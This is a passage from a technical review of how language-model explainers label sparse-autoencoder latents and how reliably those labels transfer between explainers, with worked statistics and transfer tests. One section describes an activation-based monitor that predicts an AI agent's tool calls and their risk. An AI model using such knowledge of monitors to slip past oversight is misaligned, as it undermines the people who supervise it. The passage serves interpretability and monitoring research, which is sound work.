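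Near-miss texts keep some of what the label describes and change the rest. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through latents with similar decoder directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used language models to write near-miss texts. They first selected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, a common way to find "reasoning" latents. They then inserted a few of each latent's strongest tokens into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these latents became noticeably more active.

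Next, Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents. It wrote texts that activated the latents but contained no reasoning, and reworded reasoning texts so that the latents barely activated. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The definition is strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind, so a latent that usually activates on reasoning could still fail. But explainers that saw only the original reasoning texts might well have agreed on the label "reasoning".

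Translation exposes labels that leave out the fact that a latent responds only to certain languages or scripts. The test is easy to automate, and the agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) already record whether a latent responds to English, French or several languages. A label that fails may need only a small correction, such as adding "in English" to the living-room label. Karne suggests giving explainers examples in several languages from the start.

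Interventions test what a latent does to the model's output, which none of the other checks can show. For a label $z$, Paulo and colleagues' intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the latent strengthened}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that a scorer assigns to the label after reading text the model has generated. The score is high if strengthening the latent makes the label a better description of that text. A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat the same few words, which would be easy to label for any latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that seem uninterpretable from their input may have a clear effect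 on output.

These checks catch different mistakes, so a label can pass one and fail another. The outcomes below are predictions, except those from testing the living-room latent in French and strengthening the war latent.

| Label | Check it would probably pass | Check that exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of living rooms | New English texts about living rooms | The same texts in French |
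| "Stop" after "don't" | New texts written from the label | A near miss with "won't stop" |
| Names of researchers | New texts with Italian researchers | New texts with researchers from elsewhere |
| Competition in business | New texts about rival companies | Strengthening the latent, which produces text about war |

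## Using a catalogue labelled by a different explainer

People who use a catalogue rarely wrote its labels and can't run every check on thousands of latents. They may combine its labels with another model's, such as when they label a few latents themselves or compare SAEs from two catalogues. Whether a disagreement between the explainers matters depends on what the labels are for.

### Searching for a concept

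Neuronpedia lets users search its labels. A search can return an unrelated latent, which users can easily catch by reading the latent's examples. It can also miss a relevant one, and nothing reveals that mistake. GPT-4o labelled a latent that responds to Italian concepts as names of researchers, so a search for "Italy" would probably miss it.

Differences in wording, such as "going back" versus "verbs of return", should matter little if the search compares embeddings. Differences in detail matter more. The catalogue label for the latent that He and colleagues linked to the Dart programming language mentions only web development and programming, so someone searching for "Dart" could easily miss it.

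Searching two explainers' labels and keeping every result helps if the explainers miss different latents. If each search finds 70% of the relevant latents, the two together find 91% when their misses are independent, but still only 70% when their misses are identical. It is safer to run texts about the concept through the model and see which latents activate, because this doesn't depend on labels.

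### Picking the best-scoring latents

Changing the explainer can change a shortlist a lot. On Apertus, only about a third of the top twenty latents stayed the same. Any difference in labels that alters the scorer's predictions can reorder the latents, unless it shifts every score by the same amount. If one explainer's labels all score 0.1 lower, for example, the same latents still rank highest.

Scores stored in a catalogue also depend on the scorer. In the fuzzing runs that Chen took from Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 latents, scores averaged 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the scorer and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. A shortlist that mixed the two would favour latents that Gemini scored. Many latents have no stored score. Chen found stored runs at scale for only one SAE, and only 12 of the first 1,200 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had any.

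A researcher with two sets of labels can keep the latents that score well with both. With only one set, it makes sense to take a longer list of latents and read their examples. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study took between half a minute and just over a minute per judgement, so checking fifty latents would take about an hour at most.

### Counting latents by topic

Suppose someone wants to know how many latents in an SAE are about medicine. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in a count, but a small bias can ruin the count for a rare topic. If a share $p$ of latents is really about the topic, the explainer recognises a share $s$ of these, and it wrongly assigns the topic to a share $f$ of the others, the reported share is

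$$q = ps + (1-p)f$$

If 1% of an SAE's 16,384 latents (164) are about medicine, an explainer that recognises 80% of them and mislabels 2% of the rest as medical would label about 455 latents as medical. A second explainer that also recognises 80% but mislabels only 1% of the rest would label about 293, over a third fewer. For a topic that covers 40% of the latents, the same one-point difference would lower the count by only about 2%.

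Kim and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, but in differences between people. The table gives each expert's totals for the whole dictionary, including the latents that the classifier sorted.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
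| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The counts for the two large categories vary by 15% or less, while the largest count for missed syntax is 17 times the smallest. A claim that a topic is common will probably still hold with a different explainer, but a claim that one rare topic is twice as common as another may not, unless someone estimates $s$ and $f$ by checking a random sample of latents.

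### Annotating circuits

A circuit is a group of latents that work together to produce some behaviour. Researchers find circuits from activations and interventions, then use labels to explain what each latent contributes. Changing the explainer can change this explanation without changing the latents or their measured connections. Circuits are also small enough that one different label can change the explanation. If two explainers' labels match for 85% of latents, and mismatches are independent, all the labels in a ten-latent circuit would match only about 20% of the time.

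Tatsat and Shater (2026) use labels in a similar way in *Beyond the Black Box*, but they study a monitor rather than a circuit. The monitor reads an AI agent's activations just before each step and predicts whether the step requires an external tool, such as a search for financial data. Tatsat and Shater choose latents by how well they separate the two kinds of step, without consulting labels, so relabelling every latent would not change the following results. The monitor was right on 75.3% of steps with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% with Gemma 3 27B. When they set the ten most important GPT-OSS latents to zero, four of ten predictions flipped.

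Tatsat and Shater label only a few of the chosen latents, using a language model that summarises the strongest examples. Where Neuronpedia has a description, they use it as a cross-check and not as ground truth. This is sensible, but the labels still matter to their argument. A probe on the raw activations was more accurate, at about 81% for both models, but they keep the SAE because people can inspect its latents.

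They also conclude that the latents most useful for predicting a tool call's risk are mostly about authentication, accounts and credentials. All five labels they list for Gemma fit this description, but for GPT-OSS only "password generation / programming" clearly does. The other four include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". A second explainer could therefore change the conclusion for GPT-OSS by labelling one latent differently.

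### Comparing two SAEs

If two SAEs have labels from different explainers, a gap between their average scores could come from the SAEs or from the explainers. An explainer whose labels always score 0.1 lower would make the SAE it labelled look worse without changing the ranking of that SAE's latents. Disagreements that cancel out over many latents would have little effect on the comparison.

Using one explainer for both SAEs removes the most obvious problem, but the choice of explainer can still affect which SAE looks better. He et al. scored three sets of Neuronpedia labels, and their results show this effect, although they weren't testing for it. With the default labels by GPT-4o mini, the SAE for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B had the highest generative accuracy of the six SAEs, at 37.6%, and the one for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B came fifth, at 21.0%. With GPT-5's labels, the 27B SAE fell to fifth,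 at 35.3%, and the 9B SAE rose to fourth, at 38.9%. The 27B SAE therefore went from 17 points ahead to 4 points behind, and because each figure covers 300 latents, that swing is too large to be sampling noise.

Comparisons across experiments are risky even when the explainer is the same. In van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of explainers, the main Apertus SAE had an average detection score of 0.617 with Gemini Flash's labels. In their comparison of architectures, the same SAE scored 0.700 with the same explainer and corpus. That difference is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the three architectures. The two experiments may have included different kinds of latents, and a reader comparing two papers could not notice such a difference.

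The best design has both explainers label a sample of latents from each SAE. If the same SAE scores higher with both explainers' labels, the result doesn't depend on which of the two explainers is used. If the order reverses, as it did for the two Gemma SAEs, the scores don't show which SAE is easier to interpret. Intruder detection is an alternative that needs no labels.

### What relabelling has changed so far

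Few studies have directly tested whether results transfer between explainers. One that did, Karne's study of Serbian scripts, ran the same analysis with two sets of labels. The main ratio barely changed, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the labels were used only as a filter, which hardly affected the ratio.

The results from He and colleagues are more informative because their scores depend directly on the labels. The table gives averages over the six SAEs, in percent. The input score is the more lenient test of what activates the latent, and the output score measures how well the label describes the latent's effect on what the model writes.

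| Labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (default) | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger explainer raised generative accuracy by 13 to 16 points but the output score by only about 3. Relabelling would therefore be much more useful for learning what activates a latent than for steering the model with it. This fits the earlier finding that explainers describe a latent's output better when they see the words it promotes.

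No published study seems to have repeated a label search, a topic count or a circuit analysis with a second explainer's labels. Claims about whether such results would hold with another explainer's labels are therefore inferences from label scores and similarities, often measured on a few hundred latents.

### Mixing labels made from different examples

Kim and colleagues' DECODE system shows how mixing labels from different explainers could affect later results. It uses disagreement between its three explainers as evidence about a latent, although Llama was given different examples from the other two.

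The interface guides the experts towards calling a latent noisy if they see no pattern in its examples and the explainers' labels have little in common. The classifier that sorts the remaining latents also uses measures of consensus. Expert 1 sorted only 16 latents as noisy by hand, so the classifier added nearly all of the 7,123 latents in that expert's final noisy group. If the different examples lowered the consensus, some of these latents may have a clear pattern.

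This wouldn't necessarily overturn the main finding that noisy latents are the most common failure, since the experts also found many noisy latents by reading examples. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how the diagnoses would change with other explainers. Giving all three explainers the same 20 examples would be an easy improvement. At EleutherAI's 2024 estimate of $160 per million latents, relabelling all 16,384 latents with GPT-4o mini would cost less than $3.

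### A transfer test

Someone who wants to combine a catalogue with another explainer's labels can test whether this is safe:

1. **Draw a random sample of latents.** Two hundred is a reasonable number. The sample should come from the latents the analysis will use, because agreement can differ a lot within one dictionary. SAEVerbalizer's labels, for example, agreed with the catalogue for 56% of one group of latents and 80% of another.
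2. **Relabel them with the second explainer.** It should get the same examples and the same instructions as the first. If the catalogue doesn't include the original examples, both explainers need to label the sample again.
3. **Have people match the labels.** Raters pick the partner of each new label from nine options, the old labels for that latent and its eight nearest neighbours, without knowing which explainer wrote which set.
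4. **Compare predictions.** One scorer uses each label to predict the same held-out texts, including near misses, and Cohen's kappa shows whether the mistakes coincide.
5. **Rerun the analysis.** The researcher repeats the search, count or comparison with the second set of labels, after deciding how large a change would matter. A search needs new labels for the whole dictionary, because every label competes for a place in the results.

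Suppose the raters match 170 of 200 pairs, or 85%. The approximate 95% interval is

$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} = 0.85 \pm 0.05$$

so the true rate is probably between 80% and 90%. With 50 pairs the interval would be twice as wide, and halving it would take 800. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a rate of 80% to 90% means that between about 1,600 and 3,300 labels would fail to match.

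Some of the 170 matches may be lucky guesses. If raters recognise a share $d$ of the pairs and guess among nine options for the rest, then $0.85 = d + (1-d)/9$, which gives $d = 0.83$. The correction is small here, but it would be larger with fewer options or a lower match rate.

The first explainer should also label the sample a second time from the same examples. If raters judge that 87% of its own label pairs match, then 85% for the two explainers is almost as good as it could be. If the figure is 99%, changing the explainer makes a clear difference. In the final step, a topic count that rises from 300 to 330 with a new explainer isn't alarming if rerunning the old one raises it to 325.

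None of this takes long. Labelling 200 latents with the second explainer, relabelling them with the first, and scoring all three sets of labels would take about 1,000 language-model calls if each scoring call covers all of a latent's texts. Van der Ben and colleagues made about that many calls per hour. At a minute per pair, each rater would need a little over three hours for one set of matches.

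The steps can give different answers, and which step matters most depends on the intended use. Labels that differ in detail may pass the matching test but lead to different predictions. This is a problem for a shortlist of the best-scoring latents, but perhaps not for a count of broad topics. The final step tests the result itself, but passing it supports only that analysis.

### The stability check

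Van der Ben and colleagues propose a simpler test, which they call a stability check, for anyone who wants to draw conclusions from label scores. The researcher repeats the scoring several times while changing one factor, then calculates two numbers:

- **The intraclass correlation (ICC)** should be at least 0.5. A lower value means that a latent's score depends too much on the factor that changed.
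- **The top-k Jaccard lift** should be at least 2, meaning that the lists of best latents overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict.

They recommend changing the sample of examples by default, because this takes few resources and the sample often causes the most instability. They advise treating a score that fails either threshold with caution, and not using it to compare papers unless the methods are standardised. They also say that passing both thresholds is a minimum condition and doesn't show that a score is valid.

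Someone who reuses a catalogue would change the explainer instead. In van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of explainers, detection meets these thresholds on both models, simulation meets them only on Pythia, and purity and fuzzing fail on both.

All of these failures come from the ICC, because the threshold for lift is very easy to meet. With 250 latents, two top-ten lists that share a single latent have an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053. The overlap expected by chance is 10/490, or 0.020, so the lift is 2.6 and the check passes, even though nine of the ten latents differ. The threshold is even easier to meet in a full dictionary of 16,384 latents, where one shared latent gives a lift of about 170. A researcher choosing latents for further study should decide how many shared latents would be enough and check the number directly.

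The check also covers only scores, so it can't replace the matching and prediction steps of the transfer test.

### What a catalogue should record

Van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist has five items:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
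| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | At least one measure, either the ICC or top-k lift |

The checklist is for papers that report scores. A catalogue that others will reuse needs to include more information, starting with exactly which SAE it labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses Neuronpedia labels as training and test data, and describes dictionaries that expand Llama 3.1 8B's activations 32 times and have 32,000 latents per layer. These figures are inconsistent, because the activations have 4,096 dimensions and a 32-fold expansion would give about 131,000 latents, while 32,000 would be about an eightfold expansion. Anyone reusing the labels needs to know which dictionary they belong to, since latent 500 in one has no particular connection to latent 500 in the other.

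Tatsat and Shater's tables contain another possible mix-up. They list latent 10,969 in both layer 40 and layer 53 of Gemma, each time with a label about passwords. The numbering of latents is usually arbitrary, so a number would rarely have the same meaning in two layers by chance. The match may not be an error, but someone could have looked up one of the labels in the wrong layer. Storing the SAE's full name with every label would make such mistakes easier to find.

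A record of the explainer's version also needs a date, because a company can update a model without changing its public name. Van der Ben and colleagues call their main explainer "Gemini Flash" and cite the report on Gemini 1.5, so readers have to infer the version. The full prompt and the labelling method matter too. Han and colleagues got much better labels from GPT-5 with the same examples when they let it test its guesses.

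A catalogue should also store the examples themselves, with each token's activation strength. A description such as "ten examples from the top hundred" isn't enough for a second explainer to work from the same evidence.

If a catalogue includes scores, it also needs to include the scorer's name and version, the test texts and every answer. Neuronpedia's stored runs include the texts and the scorer's answers but not which tokens were marked. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code and guess which version had been used. The guess matters because if the marks in the inactive texts had instead been placed at random, the accuracy of the rule that ignores both the label and the words would fall from 0.979 to 0.880. The rule would then beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. Chen also found that in 112 of those runs, the score displayed on the site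 differed from the one recalculated from the stored answers.
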